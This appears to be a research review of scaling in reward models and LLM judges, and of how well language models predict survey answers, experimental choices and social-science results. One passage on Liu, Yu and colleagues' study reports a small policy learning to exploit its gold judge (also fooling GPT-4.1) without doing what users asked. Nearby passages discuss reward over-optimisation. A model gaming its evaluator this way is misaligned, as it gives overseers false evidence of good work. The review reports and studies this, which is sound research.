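Policies trained with direct judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and clearly better in five. The average lead of 126 points means the gold judge would pick the directly judged policy's story about two times in three. The intervals account only for chance variation in the comparisons between stories. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, so repeating the training could give a different result.

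Either the reasoning or the training method could explain the reversal, because direct judges trained on the correct verdicts, while reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by comparing versions of one reasoning judge from different points in its training. Training with the version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with the later version, which was 82.3% accurate.

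Judge size had a more consistent effect. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1488 under a direct judge of the same size, 1549 under an 8-billion-parameter direct judge and 1719 under a 14-billion-parameter one. Across all matched runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges, although the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

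All these ratings depend on the gold judge, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That accuracy was also measured on fixed pairs of human-written stories, so it may not hold for stories from a heavily optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best directly judged policy opened with the same line, which a person would notice after reading ten of them but a judge that sees two at a time can't detect. The gold judge also answers directly, so it may share quirks with the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the policies' stories, it chose the directly judged policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

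*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to show the opposite. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and smaller judges scored each answer from 0 to 9. When policies were trained with direct (non-reasoning) judges, their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger direct judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their gold scores kept rising.

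The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that the policy had learned to exploit the gold judge rather than do what users asked. The same exploit worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had expected this kind of manipulation from more capable systems, but this policy had only 8 billion parameters. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of better answers unless people also read some of them.

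The two studies agree more than they first appear to. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning judges that succeeded had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone, as in Raychev and colleagues' study, led to the same collapse as direct judges. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge had almost the same agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers (85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect), so that measure was almost no use for predicting how differently the policies trained with them would turn out.

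### How far more comparisons can go

A larger reward model still has to learn from a limited number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much any number of comparisons can improve a policy:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point. σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

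The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those 2M answers could do no better than pick the best suitable one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many answers improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ, so 500 times the data raises the limit by 37%. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation once K passes the logarithm, because moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors.

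Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this curve using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. The square root of log M fitted well at all three sizes, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. It also fitted when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels, which they tried only on the two smaller proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

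The limit does not depend on the reward model's size or on how a developer turns comparisons into scores, so a larger reward model could get closer to the limit but not beyond it. However, the proof assumes that the comparisons are the only evidence about which answers are good. A language model has also learned from its training text, so the limit applies only to what the labels can add, and a larger model could still start out better at judging answers.

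### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, the standard for judging the other nine. Accuracy correlated with the policy's results at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point. Reward models with similar accuracy still sometimes produced quite different policies.

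Correlations were much lower among reward models from different developers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 of them to train four policies, and the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This is partly because accuracy counts all errors equally. Overrating a bad answer that the policy often writes does damage, while an error about an answer it almost never writes has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because it stops the policy from converging on that answer before it finds a better one.

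A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with the smaller reward model kept improving on ordinary tests of science, coding and instruction following, while the scores of a policy trained with the larger one collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of the larger reward model's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reasons, such as formatting, compared with 40% of the smaller one's.

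The accuracy trends in the previous section therefore predict results under optimisation reasonably well when reward models differ only in size. Larger ones usually guide training better too, as three of the gold-model studies found. The trends are a poor basis for choosing between reward models that different teams built in different ways. A reward model that is 80% accurate on ordinary answers may also be less accurate on answers that a policy has learned to write.

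The same problem would arise for an AI system that looked for the action its principal would like best. The more options it searched, the more likely it would be to choose one whose appeal it had overestimated, even if it predicted the principal's everyday choices well. New labels reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same each time. A system with a single principal can get the equivalent of new labels by asking before it acts on an option unlike any that person has judged.

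## Predicting the opinions and choices of groups as models grow

Reward models learn from ratings of text, which a model could predict well without knowing much about how people worship, save or gamble. Predicting survey answers and choices in laboratory experiments tests more of that knowledge. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues measured how fast base models get better at both kinds of prediction. Most predictions improved steadily with computing power, but those for some populations and some kinds of choice lagged well behind.

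### From computing power to accuracy

The study used three sources of data. For the World Values Survey, the prompt describes a group, such as working-class millennial women with a primary education who live in rural Bangladesh and consider religion very important. The model then predicts how that group answered a question, such as one about the importance of family. The behavioural tasks come from Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments in text form. In one, a participant repeatedly chooses among four keys that give different numbers of points, and the model predicts the next choice from the earlier choices and the points they earned. The forecasting task uses the long-running panel study of Americans. For example, one respondent talked to friends and relatives by phone two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994 and once a day in 2001 and 2011, and the model predicts the answer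 for 2019.

Ziems and colleagues trained 85 models from scratch on fixed budgets of 10^18 to 10^20 operations. All the models had the same design and used the same collection of web text, so the researchers could attribute falls in loss to computing power. Loss fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. A straight line accounted for 97% of the variation in loss on the psychological experiments (r² = 0.97), 88% on the panel of Americans and 85% on the World Values Survey.

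Models this small predict people too poorly to show how much accuracy improves as loss falls. The team therefore measured both loss and accuracy for 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Combining these results with those from the small models gives a forecast of accuracy. In one reward-learning experiment, the best open model had a loss of 0.7 and predicted 72% of choices correctly. On the fitted line, 90% accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0.2, which would take about 40 times as much computing power to reach. For the World Values Survey, there is no need to convert loss to accuracy, because the loss is already the KL divergence between the group's predicted and real answers.

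### How far to trust the extrapolations

The best open model had an average divergence of 0.48 on Myanmar. This is poor, slightly worse than the roughly 0.43 for a forecast of 99/1 when the truth is 80/20. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computing power could bring the Myanmar divergence close to zero, using a slope of −0.25 from their controlled runs.

The projection depends heavily on what the slope means. The paper's calculation, 10^(0.48/0.25) = 83, makes sense only if the divergence falls by a fixed 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing power. The caption to its graph of the survey results also calls the improvement log-linear, so the straight line is the intended reading. If 0.25 were instead the exponent of a power law, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for text, 83 times the computing power would multiply the divergence by 83^(−0.25), or 0.33, and leave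 0.16 rather than zero.

| Computing power | Divergence on a straight line | Divergence under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 (impossible) | 0.09 |

A divergence can't be negative, so the straight line must flatten before it reaches zero. Sampling noise alone would keep the divergence at about 0.05 for a four-option question with 30 respondents. The estimate also combines a slope from small models with a starting point from much larger ones that other developers trained on different text. Ziems and colleagues themselves advise reading such figures as rough magnitudes. Using 83 times the computing power could plausibly improve the forecast for Myanmar a lot, but is unlikely to make it nearly perfect.

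The panel is a harder test because the model has to predict the answers of individual respondents. The best open model, Yi 1.5 with 34 billion parameters, got 65% of answers right at a loss of 0.9. Gaining five more percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times as much computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Yi used about 7 × 10^23 operations in training, so the next five points would take around 7 × 10^26. That is several times the upper figure of 10^26 that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models.

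Ziems and colleagues also estimate that accuracy on this task could not rise above 77%, however large the model. They appear to have got this limit by extending the line to a loss of zero, since 65 + 5 × (0.9 / 0.36) is 77.5. But a model with zero loss would give a probability of 1 to every answer people actually gave, so it would be right every time. The line therefore can't hold all the way to zero loss, and 77% is not a measured ceiling on how predictable the respondents are. The slow rate of improvement is better supported than the limit, although it is also an extrapolation.

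### Canada, Pakistan and Myanmar

A model can become more capable in general without getting better at predicting the answers of people in every country. Ziems and colleagues combined each open model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into a single measure of general ability. This measure accounted for 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted people's answers in Canada, but only 8% in Myanmar and 6% in Pakistan.

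They suspected that the training text was responsible, so they counted how often each country's largest cities appeared in it. In a sample of a billion tokens, ten Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, ten Pakistani cities 3,627 times and ten cities in Myanmar 761 times. Across the eight countries counted, the more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely the accuracy of predictions for that country tracked the models' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8). Eight countries is a small sample, and city names are a crude measure of how much text there is about a country's people, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn about populations from text about them.

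In the controlled runs, however, the loss for Myanmar fell steadily as computing power grew (r² = 0.9). The result for open models probably differs because of the data. The controlled models were all trained on the same text, so more computing power let them learn more from the same few mentions of Myanmar. Developers of open models choose their own training text, and they can raise a model's test scores with code and mathematics that contain nothing about Myanmar.

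Across the open models, accuracy in predicting Canadians' opinions correlated most strongly with scores on tests of common sense, such as choosing the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene (correlations of 0.73 and 0.78). It correlated much less with scores on multi-step reasoning (0.42) and programming (0.38). Much of the recent progress in language models has been in reasoning and programming, so a model's gains on those tests may overstate how much better it has become at predicting opinions.

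### Choices that larger models predict no better

The team does not expect scale alone to bring much improvement on about a third of the Psych-101 tasks. In one of these experiments, loss did not fall at all as computing power increased. Participants chose among options whose payoffs were related, so anyone who spotted the pattern could guess the value of options they had never tried. The four tasks that scaled best also involved repeated choices among options, but each option's payoff was independent of the others and had a constant average. People and models may use different rules of thumb to work out a hidden pattern.

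On seven other tasks, loss was only weakly related to accuracy. In four of the seven, though, loss fell quite regularly as computing power increased (r² of at least 0.80). A model whose loss falls in this way has become better at forecasting the group, even if it doesn't guess more individual choices correctly.

Other hard tasks involve people who differ in ways the prompt does not describe. One compares how quickly people discount future rewards, and others study risk aversion. Ziems and colleagues note that a person's attitude to risk can shift between sessions of the same experiment, so some of the remaining error may be impossible to eliminate with a predictor of any size.

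The flat results might also have come from models too small to pick up a task from a prompt. To check, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 itself, then compared sizes on five of the hardest tasks and two that had scaled well. Larger models did significantly better on both of the easier tasks, so the training data were sufficient to show an effect of size. Among the five hard tasks, size helped only on the one about discounting future rewards, whose participants were psychology students in Arizona. Fine-tuning had probably taught the models about this unfamiliar population. The other four, including risk aversion and the related payoffs, showed no significant gain. The test stopped at 8 billion parameters, so models with hundreds of billions might still do better.

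### Centaur and the dispute over what it learned

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection they had assembled for this purpose, and called the result Centaur. The full collection holds more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking and reward learning to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich, the research centre that houses the project.

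Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments. Those cognitive models are formulas that psychologists write for one kind of task, with a few adjustable numbers such as a learning rate. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on altered and new experiments to see whether what it had learned applied beyond its training experiments. In the original version of one experiment, participants send spaceships to foreign planets in search of treasure. The altered version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

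*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) praises the data but rejects the idea that Centaur brings psychology closer to a unified theory. Bowers describes two of his team's tests in a *Science* news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to respond after one millisecond in a reaction-time task. Bowers concludes that the model can't be trusted beyond its training data. The digit test counts against Centaur even if the goal is only to predict behavior, because an accurate model would predict that a human participant forgets most of the digits.

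*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* questions Centaur's success on familiar experiments too. Many of the tasks repeat the same choice dozens of times, and people tend to fall into habits. A model could therefore predict many of a participant's choices from earlier ones without relying much on what the task is about. One way to test for this is to change the instructions so that a person would choose differently, and see whether the model's predictions also change.

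Bowers also objects that Centaur explains nothing, since two systems can produce the same output by different means, as an analogue and a digital clock do. Binz and colleagues had proposed a use for Centaur that partly answers this. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the strategy behind people's choices in one experiment, and turned the description into a formula. They then corrected the formula using choices that it missed and Centaur predicted. The final formula predicted as well as Centaur, and a person could still read it. Centaur's role was to show how much of the behaviour was predictable.

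Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, suggests treating Centaur as a strong predictor for the kinds of tasks it was trained on, not as a general model of human nature. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. The models had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, but their predictions matched the distribution of human answers in new studies 12% and 13% better than GPT-4o's did. The gains were largest close to the training data, which fits Madden's view. Training on some of an experiment's conditions improved predictions for its other conditions by 71%, compared with about 26% for entirely new studies.

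### Predicting the results of experiments

The result of an experiment is usually a difference between groups. If 50% of people support a policy and 52% support it after reading a message about it, the effect is 2 percentage points. A model that forecast 60% and 62% would get the effect right but both levels of support wrong. One that forecast 50% and 56% would be closer on support but would predict an effect three times the real size.

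Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as a variety of Americans would, with and without seeing the message being tested, and took the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

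The later version in *Nature*, with Ashokkumar as lead author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained strong, about as high as for pooled human forecasts. It was also high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model can't have memorized their results. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each test many treatments, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

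In a commentary on the paper, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the actual effects. This error does not affect the correlation between them. A researcher who knew the factor could halve the predictions, but finding it requires real experiments, and it may differ from one topic to another. Bickley also reports that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples, and that averaging the model's forecasts with people's gave better results than either alone, which suggests that the model and the human forecasters made partly different mistakes.

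These studies give only indirect evidence about scale, because they compare finished products that differ in more than size. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07 and GPT-4's at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The improvement from one generation to the next was large, but it was measured on a single study.

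Some kinds of results remain harder to predict. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, according to an account in *The AI interviewer*. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, such as when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones. Predicting what will work for a particular group therefore requires predicting interactions correctly. For field experiments, which test interventions in everyday settings, another team's method chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that this method did worse on studies of gender and studies outside the West, similar to the uneven results for Canada and Pakistan.

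Researchers can also be misled if they treat simulated respondents as a real sample. Ten thousand simulated answers cost little more than a hundred, and the usual statistical formulas would give them a tiny margin of error. Madden warns that this precision is misleading because extra answers from one model repeat that model's errors about the population.

### Against a national average and an old survey

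A language model's forecast of how a group will answer is useful only if it beats what a statistician could produce without the model. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, made that comparison for groups defined by attributes such as age, sex, education and region in about 40 European countries. Each predictor started from the national result for a question and estimated how one group differed from it. One baseline assumed no difference. Another, called carry-forward, reused the group's last published gap from the national figure, and a third added the group's typical departure on earlier questions with the same answer format.

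Imam compared these with an open language model fine-tuned on 12 million published group results, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. The table gives the average total variation distance between the forecasts and the survey results, as a percentage.

| Predictor | 278 held-out questions | 1,000 group answers to new questions | 2,145 group answers from later surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| National figure | 5.6% | – | 5.1% |
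| Carry-forward | 5.5% | – | 4.1% |
| Typical departure of the group | 5.1% | – | 5.0% |
| Imam's fine-tuned model | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | – | 3.7% and 3.3% | 3.7% to 3.9% |

The national figure is within 6 percentage points of a group's, so knowing someone's age, sex or region adds fairly little to a forecast of their opinions. The language models capture some of this added information. On new questions, the newer Claude model's error was about 10% lower than its predecessor's and about 30% lower than the fine-tuned model's. Part of the remaining error is sampling noise, which averages about 2.3 points for a question with a 70/30 split in a group of 250 people.

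On later surveys, the language models' lead over simple methods nearly disappears. Most of the questions in those surveys repeated ones from earlier years, and using the old gap as the prediction came within half a point of the Claude models and beat the fine-tuned model. Some of the survey results may also have been in the Claude models' training data. A large language model currently adds little where good past data exist for the same question and group, and is more useful for questions that nobody has asked before.

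Imam founded the company that sells the fine-tuned model and has released neither its weights nor its training data, so others can't repeat the work exactly. The paper does report results that go against his commercial interest, including Claude's lead on new questions. In a test with an earlier version, the fine-tuned model's adjustments increased the forecast error from 5.1% to 6.2% on an unfamiliar survey from a transit operator.

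The same paper forecasts how passengers will respond to a planned metro closure that will lengthen some journeys. A standard formula from transport planning predicts that 9.3% of affected riders will drive, travel less or change their travel times. The fine-tuned model predicts 11.8% when it is given that estimate to adjust, and 45% when it is not. Without the estimate, its answers barely depend on the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, but Imam has already fixed the 11.8% forecast and its scoring rule so that others can check the forecast against what riders do.

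## How post-training changes a model's predictions of people

Most of the scaling results in the previous section come from base models, but the assistants that people use have also had post-training. That training rewards answers people approve of, which can differ from what they do. Someone rating a model's replies might prefer the one that forgives an unfair offer, then angrily reject the same offer in a game played for money. If post-training shifts a model's predictions towards approved behaviour, an assistant could predict what people do less accurately than the base model it came from.

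### How a reward shrinks minority answers

When developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models. The policy that does best under this rule has a simple form, known as an exponential tilt:

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(r/β)

The trained policy's probability for each answer is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the rewards have more influence.

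Suppose that 70% of players forgive an opponent who cheated them, 30% retaliate, and a base model gives exactly these probabilities. Suppose also that forgiving earns one more point of reward than retaliating, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that 73% of raters prefer forgiving.

| β | Odds of forgiving multiplied by | Forgive | Retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 1 | 70% | 30% |
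| 1 | 2.7 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 99% | 1% |

With β at 0.5, retaliation falls from 30% to 5%, even though 27% of raters preferred it.

The tilt lowers the predicted probability of whatever raters like less, even if most people do it. If 70% of players retaliated, the same tilt would change an accurate forecast of 30% forgiving to 76%. The tilt can also improve a forecast. If 95% of players forgive and the base model predicts 50%, the tilt raises the forecast to 88%.

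Post-training does make real models' answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B before and after post-training, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the post-trained model's fell into 3.6. But these are the model's own answers, and its predictions about other people may not become less varied.

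### Repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In one game, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent a message in each of 20 rounds, and a human buyer decided whether to trust it. In others, people divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, or played ten rounds of a simple two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

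For each decision, the model read the rules and the history so far. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce each possible decision, such as "accept" or "reject", as the next token, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

| Task | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
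| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

A comparison counted only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on the decision words and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, base models still led 380 to 100. They also led by about five to one when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so a difference in format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to predict what a participant had decided, or to play someone selfish, didn't help much.

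The base models' lead over their post-trained versions grew with size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. The gap can widen even when the larger base model predicts people less well. For Llama 3.1, the base version's correlation fell from 0.45 at 8 billion parameters to 0.39 at 70 billion, while the post-trained version's fell further, from −0.03 to −0.27. The negative correlation means that the larger post-trained model tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

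In all of these repeated games, people played against language models or strategies taken from them. Some participants saw only a human name for their opponent, and others knew the opponent might be artificial. People might bargain differently with one another, so the results apply only to how people respond to a language model's offers and messages.

### Where post-trained models predict better

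Post-trained models did better than base models, however, when there was no history to respond to. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games, 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, and most comparisons on the first round of the repeated games. From the second round on, base models were far ahead again. This pattern suggests that post-training didn't simply damage the models, since that should have made them worse everywhere.

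Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gap between norms and behaviour. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the equilibrium than base models' did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average). In games with several rounds, people build reputations, take revenge and bluff, and a model trained on approved answers may underestimate how likely they are to do these things.

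However, the explanation combines two kinds of norm that can conflict. Raters probably approve of cooperation, but in the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. A shift towards the equilibrium could therefore come from learning textbook answers rather than what raters find fair. Shapira and colleagues point out that training text covers one-shot games extensively. They did not measure what raters approve of in any of the games, so the evidence that post-training changes predictions is stronger than the evidence for why it does.

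### SimBench: agreement and disagreement

SimBench, the set of 20 datasets described earlier, tests forecasts of how groups of people answer questions. It has 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about subgroups, with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues ran it on 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. They scored each forecast by comparing its total variation distance from the group's actual answers with the dataset average for a forecast that splits evenly among the answer options. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the even split.

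A dataset might have two yes-or-no questions, one on which people split 55/45 and one on which they split 95/5. A 50/50 forecast for both would miss by 0.05 and 0.45, an average of 0.25. One model forecasts 60/40 for both, and another forecasts 90/10 for both.

| Forecast | Score when people split 55/45 | Score when people split 95/5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 80 | −40 | 20 |
| 90/10 | −40 | 80 | 20 |

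The two models have the same average score but do badly on opposite kinds of questions, and base and post-trained models differ in much the same way. Across 13 pairs, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94). It became a loss when normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8, which is a split of about 76/24 on a yes-or-no question.

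Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training added 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by making forecasts narrower. The net gain depended heavily on model size.

| Model | 7–8B | 14B | 32B | 70–72B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5, post-trained | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 | – |
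| Llama 3.1, base | 4.1 | – | – | 1.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | −0.2 | – | – | 16.6 | 28.4 |

Hu and colleagues describe the overall trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling of model size adds roughly the same number of points. Post-trained models gained much more from size than base models did, and the larger Llama base model scored below the smaller one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at turning what they know into percentages, rather than from knowing more about people.

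Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when the model could reason for up to 4,000 tokens first. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it was set to reason harder. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning poorly matches the quick rules of thumb that people use for many of their answers.

A later study of twelve newer models, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), found a similar result for reasoning but a less clear one for model size. GPT-5 scored 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with more. OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.3 and its larger ones 56.5, but the larger models' average implies that GPT-4.1 scored about 50, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

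### Which questions are hardest

The best models in SimBench predicted answers to ordinary surveys of opinions and attitudes well, but did worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulating others, believing in conspiracies and finding jokes funny, even the top five models often scored worse than a prediction that splits people equally among the possible answers. The low scores on manipulation and conspiracies fit the idea that post-training suppresses answers raters dislike, but the reason for the low scores on jokes is less obvious.

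Forecasts also got worse when the prompt named a subgroup. The top five models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than they did for the general population on the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which subgroups differed a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

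### Why the two studies favour different models

SimBench ranks large post-trained models above base models, while Shapira and colleagues found base models far ahead in repeated games. Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict. SimBench includes only self-contained questions, with no earlier rounds to respond to, so it resembles the one-shot games and lotteries on which Shapira and colleagues also found post-trained models ahead.

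The studies also got their forecasts in different ways. Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models to state percentages, because the same models' token probabilities often scored far below zero. Shapira and colleagues used only token probabilities, which may have understated how well the post-trained models could predict people.

This can't be the whole explanation, because post-trained models outperformed base models on one-shot games with the same method. A useful next test would be to ask post-trained models to state percentages for decisions in the repeated games. If they caught up with the base models, post-training would have left their knowledge of people largely intact and changed only how researchers must ask for it.

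Forecasting a group well also doesn't guarantee that a model can act like one of its members. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had models play customers dealing with an AI agent and compared their behaviour with that of real people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best forecaster in SimBench, scored 60.3 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 71.2, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

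### Expecting people to be too rational

A model can also mispredict people by assuming that they calculate expected value, the average payoff over many plays. Suppose one lottery pays $10 with a 60% chance and $2 otherwise, and another pays $7 with an 80% chance and $1 otherwise. Their expected values are $6.80 and $5.80. A rational gambler who cared only about expected value would always choose the first, but real people often choose the second.

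In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind. The table shows how closely the models' predictions with step-by-step reasoning followed expected value, and how closely they followed people's actual choices.

| Predictor | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
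|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's own choices | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would choose much more rationally than Llama 3 70B did, but its predictions were no more accurate. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

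Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices for all four models, but it increased the average squared error for three of them. The models that reasoned named the same gamble every time they were asked about a problem, so their forecasts were always 0% or 100%. They ranked the problems better but exaggerated how strongly people favoured one option. This may be why post-trained models can do better on lotteries in Shapira and colleagues' study, which scored models by correlation, and still overestimate how rational people are.

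Liu and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't show that post-training causes the error. The researchers suggest that the error may start earlier, because authors and editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from. People make the same error about each other. In a second experiment, people and models saw what someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, and both mostly assumed that the chooser had acted rationally. A model could learn this assumption from human writing, and people checking its predictions by intuition might not notice the mistake.

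Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but they often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. Although these were the models' own answers rather than predictions of what people would say, they suggest that the effect of scale depends on the type of judgment.

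### Training models to simulate people

If rewarding approved answers distorts predictions, developers could instead train models on what people do. For *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets of conversations, role-play, psychology experiments and other behaviour. When a conversation had no description of the speaker, they had a model write one from the first 60% of the turns, so that the description could not reveal how the conversation ended.

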